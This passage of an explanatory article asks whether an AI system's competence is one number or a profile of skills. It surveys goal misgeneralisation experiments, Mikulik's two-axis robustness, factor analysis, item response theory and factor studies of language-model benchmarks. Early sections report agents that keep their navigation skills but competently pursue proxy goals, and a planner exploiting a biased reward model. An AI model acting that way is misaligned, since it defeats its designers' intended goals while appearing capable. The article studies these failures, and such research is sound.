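# Whether an AI System's Competence Is One Quantity or a Profile of Separable Skills

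## Competence, goals and change of environment: the terms of the question

The competence of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what the system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do or aims at. Much of the technical literature calls this "capability". Some researchers describe it with a single number for each system. Others list separate skill levels for each system and allow that one level may fall while another stays the same. The choice matters a good deal when a system moves from the situations in which it learned to new ones, because people then want to say how much of its competence remains.

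An experiment with a simulated mouse shows why it can be hard to say whether an AI system is still competent after its environment changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the mouse in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner, and it learned to get there. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went through the new mazes to the empty upper right corner. It still seems competent at navigating mazes, but it no longer succeeds at reaching cheese. It may have lost that ability, may never have had it, or may have it without using it.

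### Agents, rewards and shifts

The mouse is an agent: a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, and for every situation the policy gives a probability to each available action. Nobody writes this rule by hand. In reinforcement learning, the method behind the mouse, designers supply a reward, a number that the environment returns after each action, and an algorithm adjusts the policy over many attempts so that the total grows. More exactly, the algorithm tries to raise the expected return, which is the average over attempts of

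r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If touching the cheese brings the reward, a policy that gets to the cheese quickly has a high return.

The training distribution is how often each kind of maze turns up during training. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the one the agent meets afterwards. Some shifts are harmless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) identifies the kind that sends a mouse to an empty corner by comparing the true goal, "go to the cheese", with a proxy goal, "go to the corner". It calls a maze distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the corner goal does badly on the cheese goal. Distinguishing mazes make up a share α of the training mazes and a larger share β of the later ones.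 When α is near zero, a corner-seeking policy earns almost as much return in training as a cheese-seeking one, so the two are hard to tell apart by their return. For the mouse whose cheese was always in the corner during training, α was exactly zero. When β is near one, the difference between the policies shows in almost every later maze.

### What the mouse can do and what it goes for

In most of this work, an agent's goal is the outcome that an observer would say its behaviour tends towards. This definition doesn't require the agent to want anything. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) defines competence differently: a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". Harding and Sharadin developed this account with language models in mind, and they need a technical substitute for trying because such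 systems may have no intentions. The "if" separates competence from goals, since an agent may be able to do something that it never does.

Their running example is a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict proves little about his competence, because he may have been lucky. A wrong verdict in a dark room also proves little, because bad light impairs his performance but not his competence. Even a long run of correct verdicts can mislead. If all the forgeries in the room happen to be in worse condition than the genuine vases, Kevin could score perfectly by sorting them by condition, even if he is unable to detect a forgery.

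The mouse in training seems much like Kevin sorting by condition. It reached the cheese in maze after maze by going to the corner, where the cheese happened to be. On this account, its training record was weak evidence that it could find cheese at all. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities that hold only in a particular environment, so one might credit the mouse with an ability to reach cheese in mazes that keep the cheese in the corner. But asking whether the mouse is *still* competent at finding cheese assumes that it once was, which the training scores do not establish.

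It also helps to distinguish tasks from skills. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as a particular specification of a problem, typically a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions. For an agent, a task is a complete piece of work with a criterion of success, such as reaching the cheese. A skill is an ability that contributes to success on several tasks, such as avoiding walls, finding a route or telling cheese from its background. A mouse that heads for a fixed corner needs to avoid walls and find a route, but it does not need to recognise cheese. Failure at the task therefore does not show which skill is missing, and an agent that has every skill may still fail because it is pursuing a different goal.

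### Two ways to fail after a shift

A capability failure is a failure after a distribution shift in which the system no longer acts capably. In competent misgeneralisation the system does act capably after the shift, but towards something other than the intended goal, the one its designers trained it to achieve. The commoner name is goal misgeneralisation. (Langosco and colleagues use "competent misgeneralization" a little more widely, so that it also takes in classifiers that rely on unreliable features of their inputs.)

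One agent can show both kinds of failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, in an order it does not know at the start. In training it has a partner that visits them in the correct order, and it learns to follow. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they left its view alone and gave it a partner that took the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner past the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. With its navigation intact, it scored well below zero, whereas an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

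A poor score can come from a lack of competence or from the wrong goal, and the two are worth separating because greater competence can make the second problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans. The agent has learned a transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which predicts the next state from the last state and action, and a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), which estimates how rewarding a state is. It imagines sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores the results. A better transition model should make capability failures rarer. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching states that the reward model overrates.

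In such a planner, competence and goal are clearly separate because they sit in different components. They are harder to distinguish in the mouse, whose policy is a neural network that turns a picture of the maze into a move. It has no separate transition model to inspect, so observers have to infer both competence and goal from its behaviour. That behaviour can remain orderly outside training. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that maze agents facing unfamiliar pairs of objects chose between them in a largely consistent order.

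### Mikulik's two axes

The distinction is older than these experiments. In August 2019 Vladimir Mikulik published *2-D Robustness*, a short note on a framing he had worked out with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger. Robustness, or how well a system keeps working outside its training distribution, is usually measured as one number. A natural choice is the drop in performance on the designers' objective from the old situations to the new. A mouse that walks briskly to an empty corner and a mouse that jams itself against a wall can show the same drop.

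Mikulik proposed two dimensions of robustness, "something like" capabilities and alignment, where alignment is the match between the objective the system pursues and the one its designers trained it on. The jammed mouse scores low on capabilities, while the mouse in the corner scores high on capabilities and low on alignment. On this view, more robustness is not always better, because people might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation than to pursue the wrong goal competently. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2019), strongly agreed with the distinction. He preferred to think in terms of robust capabilities with a non-robust goal, and to set aside the harder question of whether a system performs some kind of internal search.

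Mikulik acknowledged that robustness as a single number has clear metrics, whereas the two-dimensional version had as yet no "obvious way to ground its two axes in measurable quantities". He recommended it as an intuition. One reader of *2-D Robustness* suggested measuring the capabilities axis by inferring from the agent's behaviour the reward function it appears to pursue, training a fresh system until it does equally well on that function, and counting the training steps. Others doubted that capability failures could be distinguished from wrong goals at all. A robot that plans badly in a new setting looks like a capability failure, but a critic can always redescribe it as perfectly pursuing some stranger goal. The commenter who raised this point thought it went too far in practice, since people can often tell incompetence from a wrong aim, for instance by experimenting with a little further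 training.

A year later, Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, called an agent capability robust if it performs well outside its training distribution on the objective it appears to be optimising. This ties competence to whichever goal the agent turns out to have. The definition also depends heavily on what "well" means, as one commenter complained.

These exchanges were about whether capabilities and alignment can vary independently. They put capabilities on a single axis, though Mikulik's argument requires only that what an agent can do be kept separate from what it pursues. A single axis also requires weighing different skills against each other. If, after some shift, a mouse still avoids every wall but can no longer tell cheese from floor, its position on the axis depends on how much recognition counts relative to wall-avoidance. Shah and colleagues' table of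 their own examples lists more than one capability for four of the five. The agent among the spheres, for example, has two, traversing the environment and imitating another agent.

### One quantity or a profile

The strongest case for one quantity is that each system has a level of general competence, and its results on particular tasks reflect that level, apart from noise and some minor specialisation. On this view, a distribution shift lowers the level by some amount, possibly zero, so there is a single answer to how much competence survives. Substantial evidence supports it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each AI model one number and finds that these numbers predict scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, rather well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 language models on ten benchmarks and attributes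 75% of the variation in scores to one underlying variable. Anyone who thinks competence is a set of unrelated skills has to explain why scores on such different tests rise and fall together.

Both results, however, compare many models under ordinary test conditions, and neither tests a system in a changed environment. *AgentPerturb* (2026) comes closer by measuring the percentage of its normal score that a model loses when the conditions of interaction change. It compares that loss with a published index of general capability. Across ten models, the more capable ones tended to lose less, but the association was weak and not statistically significant. Two DeepSeek models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, were one point apart on the index, but their losses on one benchmark differed more than tenfold. A defender of the single quantity can fairly reply that a system's level of competence is distinct from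 its resistance to disturbance, but predicting what a system will do after a shift then takes two numbers.

On the rival view, competence is a profile of skill levels, and any total is a summary that depends on the weights somebody chooses. A shift in the environment affects particular skills. Turning an agent's view upside down, for example, may ruin its steering but leave intact whatever does not depend on sight. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) accordingly proposes to compare each system with a human sample on ten cognitive faculties. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) reports a highly uneven, "jagged" profile in the systems of its time, which could not learn continually and had deficits in visual reasoning. It adds that strengths in one area can compensate for weaknesses in another, so a good overall result may hide a gap. Even *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that a single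 number cannot fully describe a model, and cites an analysis that found a second component, in which strong coding is associated with poor vision and mathematics.

The profile view also has a weakness, because someone has to choose which skills to list, and a long enough list will fit almost any pattern of results. More careful testing alone will not settle the matter. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that an average score and an estimate of mastery over researcher-specified skills are different constructs and are not directly comparable.

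### What it takes to retain capabilities

Langosco and colleagues write that in competent misgeneralisation an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal". If competence is one quantity, the mouse finding its way through an unfamiliar maze is evidence about its general level, and so indirectly about whether it could reach the cheese if it tried. If competence is a profile of separable skills, the walk is evidence only about the skills it used. Those did not include recognising cheese or steering to a target whose position changes from maze to maze, so the mouse could lack either skill without visibly stumbling.

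The same paper shows that this is easy to miss. In its introduction, a similar agent trained to collect a coin "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". An agent that cannot recognise the coin lacks a skill the task requires, so its failure is at least partly a capability failure, however purposeful the agent looks. To avoid mistaking such failures for goal misgeneralisation, Shah and colleagues reserve that term for agents that keep the capabilities needed for the intended goal. An agent that moves well has mostly met that condition if competence is one quantity, but if competence is a profile, somebody has to test the agent for each skill the goal requires, including those it had no occasion to use.

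## Competence as one quantity: factor models and ability scales

An agent's performance in a maze is better evidence of its ability to recognise cheese if the two skills are closely correlated across agents. Researchers usually judge this from a table of scores, with a row for each system and a column for each test. Two main methods can reduce such a table to one number per system. Factor analysis explains the correlations among the tests by a few unobserved variables. Item response theory uses results on individual questions, and models the chance that a system of a given ability answers each one correctly. Psychologists developed both methods for testing people, and both have versions that give each system several numbers.

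### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared boys' marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics with their rank in music and with the smallest difference in pitch they could hear. All the correlations were positive. Among the 22 boys who took music lessons, finer pitch hearing correlated with marks in the four subjects, in that order, at 0.66, 0.65, 0.54 and 0.45. Rank in music correlated with them at 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.51.

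Spearman's explanation was that every such ability draws, to a different degree, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Suppose that a single variable g is all that any two measures share. Then the correlation between measures i and j is the product of their correlations with g:

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

The rule implies that dividing each correlation for music by the corresponding one for pitch gives the same quotient, λ(music)/λ(pitch), whatever the school subject. The quotients are roughly constant, at 0.95, 0.88, 0.94 and 1.13. But each correlation comes from 22 boys and has a standard error of around 0.15, so sizeable departures from the rule could go undetected.

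Spearman also argued from measurement error. Imprecise tests correlate less than the abilities behind them, so he divided the average correlation between two groups of measures by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the average correlations within each group. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the corrected correlation was 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), or 1.0, as it should be for two people aiming at the same things. For 24 village children, the formula gave 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), again about 1, for the correlation between what the gradings of intelligence had in common and what the tests of hearing, sight and touch had in common.

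But closely related subjects gave a different result. Two Latin papers and two French papers gave 0.59/√(0.66 × 0.71), or 0.86, so each language involved something that the other did not. Spearman treated this as a minor addition to the general function. He also left the nature of that function open. His phrase "or group of Functions" allows for the possibility, which Godfrey Thomson later developed, that many small abilities produce the same correlations.

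### The factor model and principal components

The modern form of Spearman's idea, as Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, give it, writes a system's score on test j as

yⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + λⱼₘfₘ + εⱼ

The scores are standardised, so that each test has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the systems. The f's are the factors, which nobody observes and which differ from system to system. The λ's are the loadings, which belong to the tests and express how strongly each score depends on each factor. The residual ε is whatever is peculiar to one test, including measurement error. The model assumes that residuals of different tests are uncorrelated, so the factors have to account for all the correlation between tests. When the factors are uncorrelated with each other, the whole table of correlations R must satisfy

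R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Λ is the table of loadings and Ψ holds the residual variances on its diagonal.

If every pair among three tests correlates at 0.8, one factor with a loading of √0.8, or about 0.89, on each test fits the correlations perfectly. The factor accounts for 80% of each test's variance (the test's communality), and the other 20% is the test's uniqueness.

Principal component analysis can be applied to the same three tests without assuming anything about what produced the scores. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, describes it as pure algebra. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue of R. For three tests with pairwise correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + 2r, 1 − r and 1 − r, which here are 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2. They add up to 3,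 the number of tests, so the first component carries 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance.

The factor model put the common share at 80%. The first principal component's share was seven points higher because a principal component summarises all the variance, including what is specific to each test, while a factor explains only what the tests share. Even with three unrelated tests, the first component would account for 33% of the variance, so a percentage of this kind means little without the number of tests.

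The two methods can diverge further when there are more tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied both to a table of 60 language models by 44 tasks and found that, beyond the strongest direction, components and factors matched only loosely. Several components mainly reflected a single task, as expected from a method that does not separate variation specific to one test from variation shared across tests.

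The last step is to estimate each system's factor score, commonly by a regression on its test scores. In the three-test example, each test score gets a weight of 0.34, so a system one standard deviation above average on every test has an estimated factor score of 1.03. A system three standard deviations above average on one test and exactly average on the other two gets the same estimate. If the model is right, this second pattern is very rare and comes from unusually large residuals. If the model is wrong, the second system is a specialist, and its factor score doesn't show this.

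### Five structures

A single factor is only one of the structures that could explain a table of scores. The formulas below follow the comparison in *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), with simpler symbols. Each test j belongs to a group k, such as the questions of one benchmark. The general factor is g, and fₖ is the factor for group k.

| Structure | Score on test j in group k | Correlation between tests i and j from different groups k and l |
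|---|---|---|
| One factor | yⱼ = λⱼg + εⱼ | λᵢλⱼ |
| Independent factors | yⱼ = λⱼfₖ + εⱼ, with no correlation between factors | 0 |
| Correlated factors | yⱼ = λⱼfₖ + εⱼ, with correlation φₖₗ between factors | λᵢλⱼφₖₗ |
| Hierarchy | yⱼ = λⱼfₖ + εⱼ, where fₖ = γₖg + δₖ | λᵢλⱼγₖγₗ |
| Bifactor | yⱼ = λⱼg + μⱼfₖ + εⱼ, with no correlation between any of the factors | λᵢλⱼ |

In the hierarchical model, the general factor g affects a test only through its group factor, and δₖ is the part of the group factor that g does not explain. In the bifactor model, g affects every test directly, and the correlation between two tests from the same group has an additional term, μᵢμⱼ.

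Suppose researchers give a large number of maze agents two tests of route-finding and two of object recognition, and scores correlate at 0.8 within each pair and at 0.5 between the pairs. A single factor cannot produce this pattern, since with equal loadings it predicts the same correlation everywhere, and independent factors cannot because they predict zero correlation between the pairs. Two correlated factors reproduce the pattern if each test has a loading of 0.89 and the route-finding and recognition factors correlate at 0.625. A hierarchical model fits equally well by attributing that 0.625 to a general factor, with γ = 0.79 for both skills. A bifactor model also fits if every test has a loading of 0.71 on the general factor and 0.55 on its group factor. In the bifactor model, half of each test's variance is general, 30% belongs to the skill and 20% to the test alone.

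The agreement between the hierarchy and the bifactor model is no accident. Substituting γₖg + δₖ for fₖ in the hierarchy gives

yⱼ = (λⱼγₖ)g + λⱼδₖ + εⱼ

which is a bifactor model in which the ratio of general to specific loading is the same for every test in a group. Dunn and McCray (2020), in *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations*, accordingly describe the two less as rivals than as different means of accounting for tests that measure several things. They also caution against a common misreading. The recognition factor in a bifactor model is what the recognition tests still share after the general factor has taken its part. An agent with a low score on it may recognise objects very well, provided its general factor is high.

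Better fit does not settle which structure to use. Dunn and McCray analysed an English test that 17,227 people had taken, with 25 grammar questions and 25 vocabulary questions. The bifactor model fitted best by some margin. But grammar and vocabulary correlated at 0.88 in the correlated-factors model, and in the bifactor model the group factors explained only about 5% of the variance in answers. They saw no compelling reason to report two scores. More flexible structures also fit better simply because they have more freedom. Hardy and colleagues found the closest fit to their leaderboard data with a bifactor model whose group factors could correlate, yet on answers held back from the fitting it had an AUC of 0.77, against 0.95 for the plain bifactor model. (The AUC measures how well predictions separate right answers from wrong ones; 0.5 is chance.)

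### Rotation

There is a deeper ambiguity when a model has more than one factor. Hitchcock, in *More about Factor Analysis*, gives the proof in two lines. Let M be any rotation matrix, so that MMᵀ is the identity and multiplying by it changes nothing. Then

Λf + ε = ΛMMᵀf + ε = (ΛM)(Mᵀf) + ε

The right-hand side is another factor model, with loadings ΛM and factors Mᵀf, and it predicts the same scores. There are infinitely many rotations, so infinitely many sets of factors fit equally well.

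For the maze agents, the choice of axes can determine whether competence looks like a profile or largely one quantity. If the two factors must be uncorrelated, one solution gives the route-finding tests loadings of 0.84 and 0.30 on the two factors and the recognition tests loadings of 0.30 and 0.84. These factors would naturally be named "route-finding" and "recognition", with each test drawing a little on the other skill. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the route-finding tests loadings of 0.81 and 0.39 and the recognition tests loadings of 0.81 and −0.39. The first factor now looks like general competence and the second like a leaning towards one kind of test over the other. Both sets of loadings imply the same correlations, 0.8 within each pair of tests and 0.5 between the pairs.

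In practice researchers choose a rotation by convention, and the choice adds no information about the agents. The usual rotation, varimax, makes the squared loadings on each factor as unequal as possible, so that a few tests load strongly on each factor and many load weakly. For the maze agents, varimax gives the first solution. An unrotated principal component analysis gives the second, because it puts as much variance as possible on the first axis.

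A University of Toronto lecture on factor models calls this a problem for anyone who wants to discover the true causal factors, as psychologists did when they looked for independent factors of intelligence in test scores. Calling a factor a skill requires evidence from outside the table of scores, such as a change to the agent or its surroundings that damages performance on only the tests that load on that factor. A single-factor model avoids the problem because the only possible change to one axis is to reverse its sign, but this helps only if there really is just one factor.

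### How many factors

The most popular rule for choosing the number of factors is Kaiser's, which keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, on the ground that a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single test. In the scree test, the researcher plots the eigenvalues in descending order and looks for the bend where the curve flattens. A third approach adds factors until together they explain a chosen share of the variance. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with a threshold of 85% of the variance and chose eight factors. They say this number balances several considerations, and they don't claim it is the only correct one.

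Kaiser's rule is known to count factors that don't exist. In a finite sample, unrelated tests correlate slightly by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1. The effect is large when there are nearly as many tests as systems. In a table of 60 systems by 44 tests filled with random numbers, the largest eigenvalue is typically above 3, and more than a dozen exceed 1.

Parallel analysis corrects for this. The researcher generates perhaps a hundred tables of random numbers, each with as many rows and columns as the real one, and computes the eigenvalues of every table. Going from largest to smallest, the researcher then compares each real eigenvalue with a threshold, usually the mean or the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. The number of factors is the number of real eigenvalues that exceed their thresholds before the first one that does not.

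Even parallel analysis can miss a real factor. The four maze tests were built from two skills, and their eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. With a great many agents, the eigenvalues of random data all lie close to 1, so parallel analysis keeps only one factor, as Kaiser's rule does. Once a strong first factor has absorbed most of the variance, a comparison with data that have no factors sets too high a threshold for the second. Revised parallel analysis compares the second eigenvalue with that of data generated from one factor. For four tests that all correlate at 0.6, the average in the example, that eigenvalue would be about 0.4. The observed 0.8 is well above this, so the revised method keeps the second factor.

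Cosemans and colleagues tested the rules on simulated data with 20 variables, three main factors and 200 minor influences that imitated the untidiness of real data. Kaiser's rule found the right number of factors at most 12% of the time and usually kept too many. Parallel analysis with the 95th percentile was right 92% to 98% of the time when the main factors explained most of the variance of each variable, but only 3% to 11% when they explained 20% to 40%. The revised version did worse with 1,000 cases than with 100, probably because larger samples made the minor influences easier to detect. Exploratory graph analysis, which links variables by their partial correlations and counts the clusters in the resulting network, was the most accurate method overall. It was right at least 96% of the time with strong factors and between 30% and 67% with weak ones. The number of factors a study reports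 therefore depends on its rule as well as its data, especially when the tests share little variance.

### From scores to single questions

The factor model treats a score as a quantity that can take any value, which does not suit an answer that is simply right or wrong. One remedy is to imagine a continuous quantity behind each answer, with a correct answer whenever that quantity passes a threshold. If the hidden quantity follows a one-factor model, the chance of a correct answer is an S-shaped curve that rises with the factor. Item response theory starts from such a curve. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a system of ability θ answers a question correctly is

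P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises around that point. For a system with θ = 1 and a question with a = 1.5 and b = 0, the function's input is 1.5 × (1 − 0), which gives an 82% chance of a correct answer. On a question with the same discrimination and b = 2, the chance is 18%. If a were only 0.5, the two figures would be 62% and 38%, and the questions would be less useful for separating strong systems from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many benchmark questions with low discrimination had wrong answers in the key.

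To estimate θ, one takes the probability of each answer the system gave, multiplies them together and looks for the θ that makes the product largest. Writing u = 1 for a correct answer and u = 0 for a wrong one, and adding up over the questions, the maximum lies where

Σaⱼuⱼ = ΣaⱼPⱼ(θ)

The left side is the number of correct answers, each weighted by its question's discrimination. The right side is the weighted number expected at ability θ. If two systems answer the same ten equally discriminating questions and each gets seven right, they receive the same θ, even if one missed the three easiest questions and the other missed the three hardest. Difficulty matters when systems have answered different questions, since seven right out of ten hard questions implies a higher θ than seven out of ten easy ones. The method is therefore useful for comparing systems that took different tests, but it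 is not sensitive to odd patterns of failure.

A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the system's ability. The standard measure is Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. For a system with ability θ = 1 and questions with discrimination a = 1.5, it is 0.56 at difficulty b = 1 and less than 0.01 at b = −3, where the system is almost certain to succeed. Hofmann and colleagues used Fisher information to choose each next question from the answers so far. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, their measurements were more valid and more stable with one fiftieth of the questions.

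Multiplying the probabilities together assumes local independence, which means that once a system's ability is known, its success on one question doesn't help predict its success on another. Ten questions about one passage of text are likely to break this assumption, which makes the estimate of θ look more precise than it is. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that the assumption can be a problem for AI benchmarks in particular. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of questions that remained correlated under every structure they tried.

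### What the numbers on an ability scale mean

The formula uses a, θ and b only in the combination a(θ − b). Doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding 100 to every θ and b. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or unit.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to regularly updated results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so the curve gives a model's expected score on a benchmark. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 can expect 39% on the first and 25% on the second, and a model at 150 can expect 59% and 72%. Raising the expected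 score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Ten points on the index therefore correspond to no fixed gain in test score. They also don't correspond to a fixed amount of competence, because the spacing comes from assuming a logistic curve, and a differently shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 post, compares capability scales to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions dictate the intervals in both. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers a partial remedy by tying the scale to human completion time. It finds that a task's estimated difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for it, so equal steps in difficulty multiply the human time by a constant factor. This gives the unit a meaning, but only for tasks where the relation holds.

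A single scale can also serve some systems badly. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own domain. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds people to the comparison, and some benchmarks are trivial for them but hard for AI models. Because no single order of difficulty suits both groups, the paper estimates four abilities for each test-taker.

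### Several abilities in one formula

Multidimensional item response theory replaces the single θ with a list of abilities. In the version that Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, set out, each question has a weight k for each ability, and with two abilities the chance of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b))

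They then add a general ability that affects every answer, which makes their model related to the bifactor structure. Given a new language model's answers to 16 questions, their model predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below seven percentage points, better than a one-dimensional model did. Hofmann and colleagues, however, found that a separate one-dimensional scale for each benchmark worked better than either a multidimensional model or a single shared scale when they tracked language models' performance on six benchmarks during training. The number of dimensions that predicts best evidently depends on what one is trying to predict.

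All these formulas add the abilities together before converting them into a chance of success, so a high ability can make up for a low one. Let θ₁ be route-finding and θ₂ recognition, and let the task be to reach the cheese wherever it lies, with k₁ = k₂ = 1, a = 1.5 and b = 1. An agent with abilities of 1 and 1 and an agent with abilities of 4 and −2 both have a sum of 2, so both succeed 82% of the time. On a task that requires only recognition, with k₁ = 0, k₂ = 1, a = 1.5 and b = 0, the first agent succeeds 82% of the time and the second 5%. The formula therefore predicts that an agent that can hardly ever recognise cheese will still reach it four times out of five, because it is so good at finding its way. That might be true in a maze where the cheese always lies in the same corner. Where the cheese moves about, both skills are necessary, and a rule that multiplied the chances of success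 on each would give the second agent at most a 5% chance.

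## How many factors studies of language models find

Companies and researchers have run hundreds of language models on the same tests. Researchers analyzing correlations between the test scores have variously found one factor, three factors, eight factors, and a general factor with smaller ones beside it. The studies differ in which models they include, which tests they use and how they decide when to stop adding factors, so their results conflict less than the counts suggest.

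### The early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors using the Hull method, which balances closeness of fit against the number of factors. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, but language modelling and reasoning at only 0.22.

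A sample of 29 models is very small for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fit the data poorly. It scored 0.61 on the Tucker-Lewis index, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and it sorted the tasks into much the same three groups.

But both analyses used the same 29 models, and two of these account for 78% of the variance in the published reasoning scores. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 scored 3.58 and 3.11 standard deviations above average on the reasoning factor, while the next-highest model scored 1.04. The factor therefore mostly separates two versions of one model from the other 27, and it shows little about how reasoning varied among those 27.

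In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) scored a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 tests. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models on the Hugging Face website. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73. The researchers used a theory of human intelligence to predict a general factor above four narrower ones: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. This factor model failed because it gave two of the narrower factors negative residual variances, which are impossible.

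Ilić and Gignac then looked for a structure in the data. Parallel analysis favoured one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly, with a Tucker-Lewis index of 0.81. A model with two correlated factors fitted little better. A bifactor model gave an acceptable fit, with a general factor behind all 12 tests and one further factor for knowledge and reading combined. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The additional factor had an average loading of 0.50, which corresponds to roughly a quarter of the variance in the tests it affected. To reach this fit, they also had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the two factors explained. They chose those pairs after seeing the correlations, so the fit is weaker support for the model than a successful prediction would have been.

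### Recent studies

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* has the simplest result, as parallel analysis indicated a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance. The data come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and cover 156 models on ten benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics, coding, long documents and following instructions. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

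Maimon and colleagues obtained their eight factors from a broader set of tasks, including summarising, conversation, legal and medical questions, and tests for social bias. Some of the factors are substantial, such as general language understanding, which has loadings between 0.78 and 0.86 on nine tasks. The factor for social and ethical judgement has no loading above 0.38, so it explains at most 14% of the variance in any task. Finding eight factors is not evidence against a general one, because the factors are uncorrelated by construction and Maimon and colleagues favour rotations such as varimax, which divide a general factor among the others.

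Hardy and colleagues analyzed answers to individual questions, using more than 4,000 entries from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six benchmarks. They repeatedly sampled questions from each benchmark and judged six structures by how well each reproduced the correlations between questions and how well it predicted held-back answers. A single general factor predicted held-back answers with an AUC of 0.90, and the bifactor model, which adds one factor per benchmark, reached 0.95. Six independent factors with no general factor also reached 0.95, but they reproduced the correlations worst of all the structures. A model's performance on a benchmark's other questions is apparently enough to predict its answer to a given question on that benchmark. The general factor is needed to explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest.

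*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) also analyzed individual questions and found a strong common factor. It used item response models and data from more than 5,000 language models to reduce six benchmarks to less than 3% of their questions. The abilities estimated for the separate benchmarks shared one factor, which had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the language models' total scores.

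Model size is missing from all these factor models, though researchers know it for most open models and it strongly predicts scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis, put it in. The data are scores for 4,395 leaderboard models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. In simplified symbols, the model for capability k and test j is

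fₖ = wₖ log n + δₖ

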